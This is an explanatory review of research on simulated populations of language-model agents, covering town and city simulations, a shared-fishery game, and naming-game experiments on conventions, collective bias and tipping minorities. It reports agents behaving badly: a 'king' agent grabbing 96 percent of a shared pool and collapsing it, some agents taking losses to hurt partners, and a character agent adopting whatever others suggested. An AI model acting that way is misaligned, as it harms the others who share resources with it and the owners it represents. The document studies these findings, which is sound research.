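# Simulated agent populations as evidence about AI systems' own collective behavior

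## Two uses of simulated populations: modelling people and studying the models

A simulated population of language-model agents is a group of computer programs that interact under rules a researcher has written, each using a large language model to decide what to do next. (A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a system that has learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives.) Researchers have placed such groups, some with two dozen programs and others with more than ten thousand, in imaginary towns, fisheries, guessing games and social networks, and recorded what happens. Some researchers want a cheap substitute for a human society. Others want to know how the models themselves behave in groups, since firms now release such programs to the public and the programs interact with one another.

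The first aim is much older than language models. Social scientists have simulated crowds and electorates for decades, usually by giving each simulated person a simple rule. For example, an opinion might be a number between −1 and 1, and a conversation might move two people's numbers closer together. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews this tradition and distinguishes two uses of language models. One is to imitate how people form and express opinions. The other is to study AI agents "as entities of interest", such as purchasing assistants or agents that stand in for members of a parliament. The collective behavior of these agents has consequences whether or not it resembles human behavior.

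### The parts of a simulated population

In this field, an agent is a language model that receives a description of a situation, chooses an action and may keep a record of past events. *The Energy Society* (2026), which simulates cooperation among agents whose survival is at risk, lists much the same abilities and adds communication between agents.

The description reaches the model as a prompt, the text it receives before it answers. A prompt for a game usually gives the rules, the permitted actions, the points at stake and the form the answer should take. The model retains nothing between prompts, so the researcher's program has to supply a memory by pasting a record of earlier events into each new prompt. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), agents met in random pairs, each picked a name, and they scored points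 if the names matched. For each of an agent's last five encounters, its prompt listed both agents' choices, whether they matched and the points that followed. The prompt did not mention that a larger population existed.

Then the model answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely words are drawn; at zero the program always takes the most likely word. Ashery and colleagues kept it above zero to mimic products in ordinary use. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, set it to zero to make their results easier to reproduce. Each round of their simulation, GovSim, represents a month in which a small group of agents fishes a shared lake. The agents choose privately how much to catch, the program makes the catches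 public, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double in number, up to what the lake can hold. The next month starts from the result, and a run lasts at most twelve months.

A single run is weak evidence because an early chance event can influence everything after it. Researchers therefore repeat the simulation from the start. Ashery and colleagues ran theirs up to 40 times per model, and Piatti and colleagues ran theirs five times per model and scenario. With only five runs, a success rate can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. Both experiments used homogeneous populations, meaning that every agent in a group ran on the same model.

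### Simulations of people

The best-known simulation of people is Smallville, a town that Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled with 25 characters in *Generative Agents*, all running on one version of ChatGPT. They wrote a paragraph about each character, and its phrases became the character's first memories. John Lin, for example, keeps a pharmacy, loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei and his son Eddy, and knows some of the neighbors. The program then added whatever a character perceived or did to a diary. The diary soon became too long for any prompt, so the program selected entries by scoring them for recency, importance and relevance. The recency score decayed by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the program last retrieved the entry. The model itself rated importance from 1 to 10 (2 for cleaning a room, 8 for asking a crush on a date). Relevance was the similarity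 between the entry and the situation at hand. The program put the three scores on a common scale, added them and passed the top entries to the model. Two or three times a game day, it also had the model draw general conclusions from recent entries and stored those in the diary.

Park and colleagues gave one character, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Within two game days the news had reached twelve others, and five of them came. In the formal test, a hundred evaluators ranked interview answers by believability. The answers came from the full agents, from versions that lacked parts of the memory, and from human crowdworkers writing in the characters' voices. The full agents ranked highest, well above the crowdworkers. But an agent can be believable without being accurate, and a ranking that places a program's answers above those of actual people cannot show how closely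 the program follows what people do.

In *AgentSociety*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) aimed for a stricter comparison. Their simulator runs more than 10,000 agents, each with an age, gender, education, personality, changing needs and emotions, and a place in a simulated city and economy. Researchers can use it for experiments that nobody could carry out on a real town. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the usual method, in which the researcher changes one thing in the simulated world and measures the effect over many runs. Piao and colleagues gave every agent in a population with Texan demographics $1,000 a month. Consumption rose and scores on a standard depression questionnaire fell, as they had in a real basic-income trial in Texas. In another experiment, 1,000 agents with profiles from census data for Columbia, South Carolina, received weather updates from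 Hurricane Dorian in 2019. The share who traveled fell from 70–90 percent to about 30 percent and then recovered, and the daily curve roughly followed records of real movement in the city.

The basic-income comparison shows only that the simulation got the direction of two effects right, which many people could have guessed. The hurricane comparison is a stronger check because it tracks a curve day by day, but it covers only nine days in one city. In both cases, the model's training data may have included accounts of the real events, so some of the agreement could be recall.

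The distinction depends on how researchers treat a mismatch between simulated and human behavior. Piao and colleagues describe the gaps between simulated and real movement at the storm's peak as discrepancies. *From Individual to Society* (2024), another survey, calls agents "human substitutes" and says they need algorithmic fidelity, meaning that a model in a given role should answer as the corresponding person would. By that standard, every departure from human behavior is an error. *OASIS* (2024), a social media simulator that can hold up to a million agents, is a typical case. Its posts spread about as widely as real ones, with an error of around 30 percent, but in shallower chains. Its makers suspected that real recommendation systems and user profiles were more complex and precise than their own.

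### Telling the two uses apart

Researchers who study the agents themselves want to explain how the models behave. If posts pass through shorter chains among agents than among people, that is a finding about agents, and it may be useful to anyone who runs a website where agents post. These researchers hope to learn about deployed agents, which act outside any experiment, for real users or owners, and whose actions affect one another. Ashery and colleagues explicitly place their work in this category, writing that it "does not treat LLMs as proxies for human participants".

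Few papers are so plain, and the vocabulary misleads, because researchers of both kinds write about societies and citizens. The stated target is still the place to begin. After that, the prompts give a good deal away. Anyone who wants to reproduce people has to supply human particulars, as Park and colleagues did for John Lin. Anyone who wants to observe the model has reason to leave them out. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had agents draw money from a shared pool, in some versions alongside a more powerful agent, and gave each agent a role such as peasant or king but no name, age, occupation, income or personality. Models have absorbed stereotypes about all of these, and a king with a biography might owe his greed to the biography. ("King" is hardly a neutral word either, and Borah ran separate experiments on the labels.)

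The data that researchers check their results against indicate a study's purpose better than the prompts do. A simulation of people needs human data for comparison, but a study of the agents themselves may not. Piatti and colleagues measure success by whether the fish stock lasts, and Ashery and colleagues compare groups with single agents and with a mathematical model. When a study of agents does include human data, the purpose is clear from how the researchers treat any difference between agents and people. Borah's game follows a laboratory experiment in which 280 people played in groups of four. Most model kings took more than the human kings had, and Borah reports this as a result about the models, without trying to correct it. The comparison is loose because the people played one round and the agents played up to twelve.

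The two uses can be confused when researchers draw conclusions from a simulation. Piao and colleagues also had agents discuss gun control. Among agents that received only arguments against their own view, 89 percent became more moderate and 11 percent changed sides. The researchers suggest that exposure to opposing opinions could curb polarization. This is a claim about people, but no people took part in that experiment. The same figures would fit equally well with the claim that language models give way easily when somebody argues with them.

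Piatti and colleagues use GovSim to assess whether models make safe decisions over a shared resource, and they also propose it as a platform for testing theories of human psychology and economic behavior. One of their experiments serves both aims. Psychologists have found that people judge the use of a shared resource partly by asking what would happen if everybody did the same. The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory about what follows if everyone takes more than the sustainable amount, and the groups kept their resource for longer. The finding that one sentence changed the agents' collective behavior needs no human comparison. But the experiment is weak evidence for the psychological theory, because no people played and the added sentence also gave each agent the exact sustainable limit, which would help even a player with no moral sense.

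### One result, two conclusions

Suppose a group of agents cooperates more than people do. The fishing lake in GovSim can illustrate the difference, with invented catches. The lake holds 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to a maximum of 100 tons, so five players can take 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If five people take 14 tons each, the remaining 30 tons grow to 60, and the lake is emptied in the second month when they try to catch 70 tons again. If five agents take 9 tons each, 55 tons remain and the lake refills every month.

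If simulated agents limit their catch where people would overfish, they are a poor model of fishermen, and a ministry that relied on them would decide that the village needs no quotas. A researcher using the agents to model fishermen would need to change the prompts, the personas or the model until the agents overfish as people do. For a researcher studying the agents themselves, the restraint is a finding, and those changes would remove it. The sensible next step is to find out whether other models behave the same way, whether the restraint survives when the agents cannot talk, and what happens when a greedy newcomer arrives, though the answers would not be evidence about fishermen.

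Park and colleagues saw this problem in Smallville, their simulated town. Other characters suggested ideas to Isabella for her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. The ideas didn't fit her character, but she rarely refused them, and she eventually said she was interested in English literature. The researchers attributed this to instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and listed it among the errors for later work to fix. Someone planning to have a software agent negotiate for them might see the episode as a warning, because an agent that adopts the wishes of whoever it talks to will represent its owner badly. But Smallville is weak evidence of that risk, because the prompts cast the agents as small-town neighbors, some of them expressly friendly or helpful, which makes it hard to separate the model's politeness from the character's.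 To tell them apart, a researcher would have to rerun the experiment without the characters.

### Why testing one agent is not enough

Some of what researchers look for, such as conventions and norms, cannot exist in a single agent. Researchers therefore have to study groups, even though it would be much easier to question one agent and assume that a group does the same. A convention is an arbitrary choice that members of a group share because each gains by matching the others, such as which side of the road to drive on. A norm is a shared pattern of behavior that lasts because of how members react to those who follow or break it, as when people in a queue scold someone who pushes in.

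Even a simple preference can emerge in a group of agents when no agent has it alone. Each agent's choice depends on the memory recorded in its prompt, which other agents' choices help fill. Agents in a group therefore face situations that never arise when a tester examines one fresh agent. Ashery and colleagues found groups that leaned toward one name although single agents had shown no preference, a bias they call "not easily deducible from analyzing isolated agents".

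Borah's experiments show a different gap, between what a model can work out and what it does when it holds power. The small model GPT-4o-mini answered correctly every time it was asked in isolation for a sustainable share of the pool. Groups of four equal agents running on that model also kept the pool going for all twelve rounds. But when one of the four became a king, free to take whatever the others had left, it took 96 percent of the remainder on average, and the pool collapsed after a single round. The isolated test measured only whether the model could find the sustainable share, so it could not show whether the model would keep to that share as king.

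Testing a model alone does give some indication of how it will behave in a group. In GovSim, the models that more often chose a sustainable amount when alone also made the shared resource last longer in groups. Borah found a similar but less certain link, across only six models, when all the agents had equal rights. When one agent had more power than the rest, individual test scores did little to predict how long the resource would last.

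## Experiments on how agents settle on a shared name

Names are a convenient convention to study because nothing about an object favors one name over another. If a whole group comes to use the same name, either its members already preferred that name or they arrived at it by interacting. Experiments with language models have produced both outcomes, and it is not always obvious which one a given result shows.

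### The minimal naming game

The experiments descend from a model called the naming game. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, stripped an earlier version down to a few rules. Their agents are not language models. Each is only a list of words for one object, and the program works like this:

1. Every agent starts with an empty list.
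2. The program picks two agents at random, a speaker and a hearer.
3. The speaker sends a word drawn at random from its list, or invents a new word if the list is empty.
4. If the hearer's list contains the word, the meeting is a success, and both agents delete every other word they have.
5. If the hearer's list lacks the word, the meeting is a failure, and the hearer adds the word.
6. The program returns to step 2.

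Four agents are enough to see how this plays out, with the invented words "bik" and "tol":

| Meeting | Speaker and hearer | Word | Result | Ann's list | Ben's list | Cleo's list | Dan's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann to Ben | bik | failure | bik | bik | empty | empty |
| 2 | Cleo to Dan | tol | failure | bik | bik | tol | tol |
| 3 | Ben to Cleo | bik | failure | bik | bik | tol, bik | tol |
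| 4 | Cleo to Ann | bik | success | bik | bik | bik | tol |

In the fourth meeting, Cleo had two words and drew "bik" by chance. If she had drawn "tol", Ann would have added it, and each word would have been on three agents' lists. Instead, only Dan still has "tol". For the group to agree, he needs to hear "bik" twice, once to learn it and once to drop "tol".

The group is certain to agree eventually. From any state, there is some chance that one agent will speak twice to each of the others and use the same word every time. With N agents this takes 2(N − 1) meetings, after which everybody has that word and no other. If the chance of such a streak is at least p, the chance that the group still disagrees after k stretches of that length is at most (1 − p)^k, which approaches zero as k grows. This proof doesn't show how long agreement will take. In simulations the number of meetings grows roughly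 as N to the power 1.5, as Baronchelli (2017) explains in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*, so doubling the group multiplies the meetings by about 2.8. For a long time most meetings fail while words spread from list to list, and then the success rate climbs steeply to 100 percent.

The rules treat all words alike, so if agents could choose only from ten given words, each word should become the shared name in about one run in ten. That rate is a baseline for judging whether a group of language models favors a particular name.

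### The game with language models

Ashery and colleagues replaced the word lists with language models. In their standard version, 24 agents chose among ten letters. In each meeting, two agents chose at the same time, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The researchers used three models from Meta (Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) and one from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

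Each agent had a memory of five meetings. Its prompt described a game of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2 and gave no sign that its partner kept changing. The program shuffled the list of letters for each agent at every meeting, so that no letter gained an advantage from being listed first. The researchers also tested the models on the rules, the history and the scores. Accuracy was above 80 percent on nearly every kind of question. The exception was Llama 2, which had trouble counting how often it had played a letter.

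With each of the four models, agents often chose mismatched letters at first, but the whole group eventually used the same one. Three models reached agreement by round 15 (the number of meetings in a round is proportional to the size of the group), and Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. In a Llama 3.1 run that the researchers plotted letter by letter, several letters were about equally popular until one pulled ahead and displaced the rest. In an earlier online experiment, groups of 24 people also reliably agreed on a name if the researchers arranged their interactions suitably, according to Penn Today's *Penn profs name game shows how social norms arise* (2015).

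With Llama 3, Ashery and colleagues also obtained agreement in groups of up to 200 agents and with all 26 letters as options. The larger groups are a real test because two agents that have met are unlikely to meet again soon, although 200 is still small compared with the populations simulated in later work. The result with 26 letters is weaker evidence that agents can negotiate a shared name, because they mostly started with the same preference. Llama 3 agents with an empty memory overwhelmingly picked A when they could choose from the whole alphabet, and the groups always settled on A.

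### How neutral agents produce a biased group

The preference for A is an individual bias, meaning that an agent shows it before any interaction. A tester can easily detect such a bias by giving the model an empty memory, asking it for a letter a few thousand times and counting the answers. The ten letters in the standard version did not include A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference among them on this test. Groups running on either model still settled on some letters more often than others.

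To find out why, Ashery and colleagues limited the choice to two letters, Q and M. All four models chose about evenly between them when their memory was empty. Llama 3 picked M in 48.7 percent of 5,000 trials, a slight lean toward Q if any, yet all 40 of its groups settled on M. All 40 Llama 3.1 groups and 36 of the 40 Llama 2 groups also settled on M.

The experiment clearly shows a collective bias for some models and some pairs of letters, but it doesn't establish one for all of them. Claude's groups split 26 to 14 in favor of M, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time. When Llama 3 had to choose between F and J, 24 of 40 groups settled on F, which could easily happen by chance.

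For Llama 3.1, the researchers traced the bias to its source by examining how an agent responds to each possible memory. After one meeting, an agent almost always played the letter its last partner had played, so it repeated its own letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. Agents did this about equally reliably whether the partner had played Q or M, and across all these memories the choice between the two letters was still close to even.

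Once an agent has had two meetings, the symmetry is gone. The table below, rearranged from the researchers' figures, gives the probability that the agent then plays its last partner's letter.

| The agent's two meetings | If the last partner played M | If the last partner played Q |
|---|---|---|
| Miss, then miss | 0.848 | 0.451 |
| Match, then miss | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| Miss, then match | 1.000 | 0.996 |
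| Match, then match | 0.999 | 0.989 |

Each row compares two memories that are identical except that Q and M are swapped. In the first row, one agent played M and saw Q, then switched to Q and saw M. It now returns to M with probability 0.848. The other agent played Q and saw M, then switched to M and saw Q. It now returns to Q with probability 0.451. These probabilities would be equal if the model treated the letters as interchangeable. Averaged over all eight memories, the probability of playing M is now 0.563, and the first row accounts for nearly four fifths of the excess over one half.

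The game amplifies a lean of six percentage points toward M. If every agent plays M with a probability of 0.563, two agents match on M in about 32 percent of meetings (0.563 squared) and on Q in 19 percent. Agents almost always repeat a letter that has just matched, so the next agents to meet them see M more often, store more instances of it in memory, and choose it more often.

Agents that always copied their last partner could not have reached this agreement. When an agent that plays M meets one that plays Q and each copies the other, they trade letters and the number of agents on each letter stays the same, so a group that began evenly split would stay that way. Agreement therefore depends on agents sometimes breaking the rule, and the table shows that Llama 3.1 breaks it more readily when the rule calls for Q.

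The researchers obtained their probabilities by giving single agents particular memories and recording the answers, and a program with the full set of probabilities could calculate what a group would do. (*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a follow-up that simulates much larger populations in this way.) Ashery's statement in the university's announcement, by Quadir, that "what they do together can't be reduced to what they do alone" is therefore too strong. But the experiment does show how easily a test of a single agent can miss the bias. Even a test with one past meeting in the prompt would have missed it, because at that stage Llama 3.1 chose M 48.7 percent of the time, which would have suggested a slight preference for the wrong letter.

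The bias also appeared in groups of Llama 3 agents when the researchers used random six-character strings as names, and when they rewrote the prompt as a narrative or as bullet points. Training a model to follow instructions does not seem to be the cause. A version of Llama 3.1 without that training initially had no preference between two strings, but after a single meeting it chose one of them 63 percent of the time. However, this version barely followed the copying rule, and after matching on the less favored string, it switched away more often than not. The test shows that a model without instruction training can favor one string, but not that a group of such models would agree on a name.

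### How many agents it takes to overturn a name

Once the rule-based agents of the minimal game agree on a word, they never change it, because no other word is left. Conventions among people are less stable. Ashery and colleagues therefore tested how firmly a group of language models keeps to its chosen letter. They filled every agent's memory with successful meetings on one letter, then introduced a committed minority of agents that always play the other letter. The critical mass is the smallest such minority that makes the whole group switch. For most models, the researchers counted a switch if 95 percent of recent meetings matched within 30 rounds.

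M was the letter that groups tended to reach on their own, and Q the letter they tended to abandon. The critical mass depended on which of the two the group already held:

| Model | Agents in the group | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

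The figures range from 2 percent to 67 percent, which is a majority. Llama 3.1 falls below that range, at zero. Groups running this model switched from Q to M without any committed agents, even though every agent's memory recorded only successes with Q.

In human groups, the usual benchmark for the size of minority needed to overturn an agreed name is about 25 percent. The figure comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), which divided 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. Random pairs named a photographed face, earning money if their names matched and losing money if they didn't. Once a group had agreed on a name, confederates joined and insisted on a different one. In five groups the confederates made up less than 25 percent, and on average only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name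 at the end. In the other five, where confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, at least 72 percent of the other members adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

Ten groups are too few to determine the threshold exactly, and Centola and colleagues did not expect 25 percent to hold everywhere. The simulations in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* gave a similar result. A new behavior did not spread when the committed share of the population was below 19 percent, and spread quickly when it was above 25 percent.

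Only Claude's 21 percent comes near the human figure, but the percentages are not strictly comparable. A human group counted as having switched if more than half of its ordinary members did, whereas the agents had to reach almost complete agreement. A looser criterion would have lowered the agents' percentages. The groups also differed in memory. The people behaved as if they remembered about 9 to 13 meetings, while most agents remembered five and those on Llama 3 remembered three. In the mathematical model that Centola and colleagues fitted to their data, shorter memories make a group easier to tip, so the Llama 3 groups may have been easy to tip partly because of the memory setting rather than Llama 3 itself.

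Comparing Q and M within one model avoids these problems, since the group size, memory and test of success stay the same. It took six committed agents to make a Llama 3 group abandon one letter and one to make it abandon the other, though with only three runs in each condition the exact numbers are uncertain. This comparison is also more useful to anyone worried about manipulation, because an attacker would find some changes to a population's behavior much easier to cause than others, and might learn which by testing the model privately. It is unknown whether human groups also favor some names over others, and Ashery and colleagues call for tests of collective bias in them.

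### Whether the rules build in the result

Rewarding the agents for matching builds in part of the result. The prompt states that matching earns 100 points and that the player wants as many points as possible, so two agents would be expected to try to coordinate. But no agent earned anything for agreement across the group, and the copying rule shows that agents can respond sensibly to each partner without the group reaching agreement. The rewards also cannot explain why M prevails over Q, since both letters earn the same points.

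A more serious concern is that the prompt asks which action Player 1 *should* play. Ashery and colleagues describe the model as an outside observer who forecasts the next move, but they treat its answer as the agent's own choice. A model may behave differently when advising a player than when it has something to gain or lose itself. The difference is probably small in a game with no conflict of interest, because good advice and good play are the same. Even in this game, though, the researchers noticed that some agents treated their partner as an opponent and accepted a loss to reduce the partner's score.

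The results also cover only choices that agents made without first reasoning in writing. The prompt told the model to think step by step, but it also asked for the letter before the explanation, and the program cut off each reply after six tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The researchers had good reason to put the answer first, since a written argument might add biases of its own.

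Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise a different version of the complaint. They found a line in the simulation code that trims an agent's vocabulary to the last matched word, as step 4 of the minimal game does. They argue that this rule makes it trivial that the agent picks the same word again. The experimenters, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the rule is a standard part of the naming game and that they are interested in how pairs with different local agreements come to agree globally.

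The objection is weaker than that answer implies. The published prompt lists the available letters and the agent's recent meetings, with no trimmed vocabulary. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents also abandoned Q when every agent had only ever matched on Q, which would have been impossible if the program had left them no other letter to play.

Such a rule does drive agreement in the naming game that De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*. They kept the word lists of the minimal game and offered no points. The model played only the hearer, which received its list and a new word and answered yes or no when asked whether to add the word. After a yes, the program deleted every other word from both agents' lists. After a no, it added the word to the hearer's list, which is roughly the opposite of what the question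 implied.

Groups of 150 agents settled on a shared word with each of the three small models tested, although groups running on Microsoft's Phi-3 at the lowest temperature had still not agreed when the simulation stopped. Agents evidently don't need points to reach agreement. But since the model was never told what its answer would do, the agreement is mostly evidence about the program's rule. The choice of model affected how quickly groups agreed. Phi-3 often answered no to words already on its list, and Llama 3.1 (a much smaller version than Ashery and colleagues used) often answered yes to words not on its list.

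### Whether the models recognize the game

Language models' training data probably includes much of the large literature on naming games. Barrie and Törnberg argue that the agents might therefore be reproducing a known result instead of forming a convention. To check, they gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the setup resembled, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game (the general class of games in which players gain by matching) and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. The response that Barrie and Törnberg print does not specifically identify the naming game.

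The experimenters repeated the exercise with eight models and also asked each whether it was playing against one player or a whole population. Every model answered, in all five attempts, that it faced one player, so the convergence the models predict is between two partners. The experimenters point out in their reply that a player who believes this should keep the first letter that works, and that if all agents did so, groups would get stuck with different pairs using different letters. They add that a memorized outcome cannot explain why committed minorities succeed, why Llama 3.1 groups abandon an established letter, or why the favored letter varies from model to model.

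Barrie and Törnberg show that the models know this kind of game, which rules out any claim that the agents discovered coordination unaided. But this doesn't establish that the knowledge drives the agents' choices, since a model may be able to describe a game and still play it some other way. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve models on the naming game and four other classic experiments, and asked each model whether it recognized them. Whether a model recognized an experiment did not predict how it behaved.

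The reply rules out the idea that agents follow a script for the whole group, since no agent can see the group and none could have learned from a textbook that M beats Q. It does not rule out that agents recall a simpler rule of thumb. A rule such as "repeat what worked, otherwise follow your partner" could come from training data, and agents that used it with small lapses would both reach agreement and give way to a stubborn minority. The experimenters accept this possibility and call the rule a natural inference from the prompt.

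Recall is a serious problem for simulations of people, as in the basic-income and hurricane comparisons. (It can also affect human subjects. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students reached the textbook outcome of coordination games more often than others did.) But in a study of the agents themselves, whatever the models absorbed in training is part of what is being studied. Still, if agents coordinate because the prompt resembles a textbook game, they may not coordinate when a similar problem comes up during ordinary work, without payoffs or numbered players. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on a game invented for the purpose, which would also help show whether coordination depends on that resemblance.

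### Repetition with newer models

The four models in the original experiment date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations behind those in use at the end of 2026. Bin Tareaf's replication keeps the main features of the design, with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five meetings. Some of its twelve models date from 2025, including four from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, but all twelve are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

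Groups on ten of the twelve models formed conventions, most of them in every run. For six models this happened after 50 meetings, the earliest point at which the test could detect agreement. Bin Tareaf kept detailed records for five of the six, and in those the agents matched in each of the first twenty meetings, always on the first name in the list. The agents had nothing to negotiate because they all saw the names in the same order and picked the first one. The program also substituted the first name whenever it could not read an answer.

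Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list, as the original experiment had done. Seven of the eight models tested this way still agreed in every run. The five fast ones now needed 75 to 129 meetings, and each group still ended on the same name as before. The eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B, failed to agree in one of three runs. The minimal game with its word lists took a median of 2,076 meetings. These models seem to share a preference for certain names, which speeds up agreement, and to resolve their remaining differences by interacting. This is less striking than agreement among agents that start out neutral, and it shows why the original experiment's shuffled lists and tests of individual bias matter.

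Small changes to the prompt could also determine whether a convention formed. Agents running on Phi-3 agreed in 90 percent of runs when the prompt described their character in a sentence, but in none when it gave the same description as a table. Agents running on a small version of Llama 3.1 never agreed in the standard setup, but they always did when the prompt gave them a self-interested personality.

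The size of the committed minority needed to change a group's shared name again varied across models. Bin Tareaf could estimate this critical mass for seven models. It was 20 percent for two of them and 30 percent or more for the other five. None fell within the 21 to 25 percent range from the human experiment, but the tested shares were too far apart for a small difference from that range to mean much. For two other models, even a 40 percent minority was not enough.

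These experiments don't show how the most capable models would play, and they provide little evidence about models that reason before they answer. Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, so the only reasoning model left was a small one derived from DeepSeek's R1. Its groups formed conventions, and they were the only ones that took no longer to agree when the lists were shuffled, although the name they settled on changed from A to E.

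## From dozens of agents to thousands: the effect of population size and network

Most groups in the naming-game experiments had 24 agents, and the largest had 200. Bigger groups are expensive to run directly. If 10,000 agents have 10,000 meetings in a round, the model has to generate 20,000 answers, two per meeting. A run of 50 rounds takes a million answers, and researchers need many runs.

### A table in place of the model

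Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded the model's behavior in advance so that they didn't have to run it during the simulation. The team includes all three researchers who ran the 24-agent experiment. In the naming game, an agent's choice depends on its memory. If there are only two words to choose from, a meeting can go four ways, because the agent and its partner each say one of the two. A memory of up to five meetings can therefore take 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 forms, including the empty one. The researchers put each form into a prompt and recorded the probability that the model gave to each word. In the simulation, a simple program looks up each agent's current memory in this table and draws a word with the recorded probability. This allowed the researchers to repeat a simulation a thousand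 times.

The shortcut works only if the table matches what the model does in a live game. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) describe two checks in the preprint of the paper. They gave Microsoft's Phi-4 each of the 64 possible memories of three meetings a thousand times and compared its answers with the table. The answers differed significantly at the 5 percent level for four of the 64 memories, about as many as chance would produce, and the preferred word stayed the same in all four. They also ran live populations of several sizes for three combinations of model and words, and the results closely followed the simulation. This second check is rougher because each live figure comes from 50 runs, or 20 for Llama 3.1, so chance could shift it by ten percentage points or more.

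The table includes only a short list of past choices. With ten words instead of two, a meeting could have a hundred outcomes and a full memory of five meetings could take ten billion forms, so the method is practical only for tiny vocabularies. It also cannot handle conversation, because agents that exchange sentences could have any number of different memories. Flint and colleagues did test a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Groups still developed biases that single agents lacked, and these grew with group size, but the cost limited how large the groups could be.

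### Three effects of interaction

The main simulations used GPT-4o, QwQ-32B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1, with every agent in a population running the same model. The researchers replaced arbitrary letters with eleven pairs of socially meaningful words, such as "man" and "woman" or "short" and "tall", because models often have biases about these. For each combination of model and word pair, they compared the preference of a single agent with an empty memory to the outcomes of 1,000 groups of 24 agents.

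Interaction could amplify an individual bias, reverse it, or produce a group bias that individual agents barely had. Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred "Mexican" to "American", and their groups settled on "Mexican" more often than that preference would predict. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", yet groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". GPT-4o agents had almost no preference between "White" and "African", but most of their groups settled on "African".

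When the rule-based naming game is adapted so that its agents favor one word by a fixed amount, it can only amplify a bias. The other two effects depend on how a model responds to its memory, as the preference for M over Q did, so they vary from model to model. All four models had nearly the same initial lean between "her" and "his", but QwQ-32B and Phi-4 groups converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 groups converged on "his".

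Flint and colleagues call these effects collective misalignment. According to the announcement from City St George's, the lead author's university, the term means a mismatch between what single agents prefer and what the group settles on, not a departure from human values. A group that settles on "his" in a word game with no context has not treated anyone unfairly, but the same mechanism could matter where the options have consequences.

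### The size at which chance stops mattering

Chance still affects which option a small group with a bias settles on. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 59.9 percent of runs with three agents ended on "African" (62.6 percent in the preprint). The share was 72.0 percent with 10 agents, 98.1 percent with 100 and, after rounding, 100 percent with 1,000.

Part of the explanation is ordinary statistics. Suppose each agent picks one word over another with a probability of 52 percent. Among 24 agents, the share who pick it typically differs from 52 percent by about ten points, so the other word often takes an early lead, which grows as agents copy one another. Among 10,000 agents, the typical difference is half a point, and the other word almost never leads.

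Above a certain population size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word, which the researchers call the strong word. That size was two agents for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". "Every run" usually means a thousand simulated runs, so the researchers could have missed a rare exception. The pattern also held when the researchers changed the memory length, the temperature or the balance of rewards and penalties.

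Testing only one population size can therefore mislead. A test with four Llama 3.1 agents would have missed the reversal from "straight" to "gay". Larger populations are also not always more likely to agree. Small groups of Llama 3.1 agents agreed on either "old" or "young", and on either "less" or "more", but large groups did not.

### Equations for a very large population

If chance averages out in large populations, it should be possible to calculate the outcome without simulating each agent. Mean-field theory does this for a very large population in which any two agents are equally likely to meet, so that only the share of agents in each state matters. Here a state is one of the 1,365 possible memories. The equation is

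dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j)

Here x_k is the share of agents in state k, and dx_k/dt is the rate at which that share changes. Each agent has one meeting per unit of time on average. The term −x_k subtracts the agents in state k that have a meeting, since a meeting rewrites their memory. The double sum adds the agents that are in state k after their meeting. The product x_i x_j is the chance that a meeting pairs an agent in state i with one in state j, and P_k(i,j) is the probability that the first agent's new state is k.

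These probabilities come from the table. If an agent in state i says "African" with probability q(i), and its partner in state j says it with probability q(j), the probability that both say it is q(i)q(j). The agent then adds a match on "African" to its memory and, if the memory was full, drops the oldest meeting. The other three outcomes work the same way.

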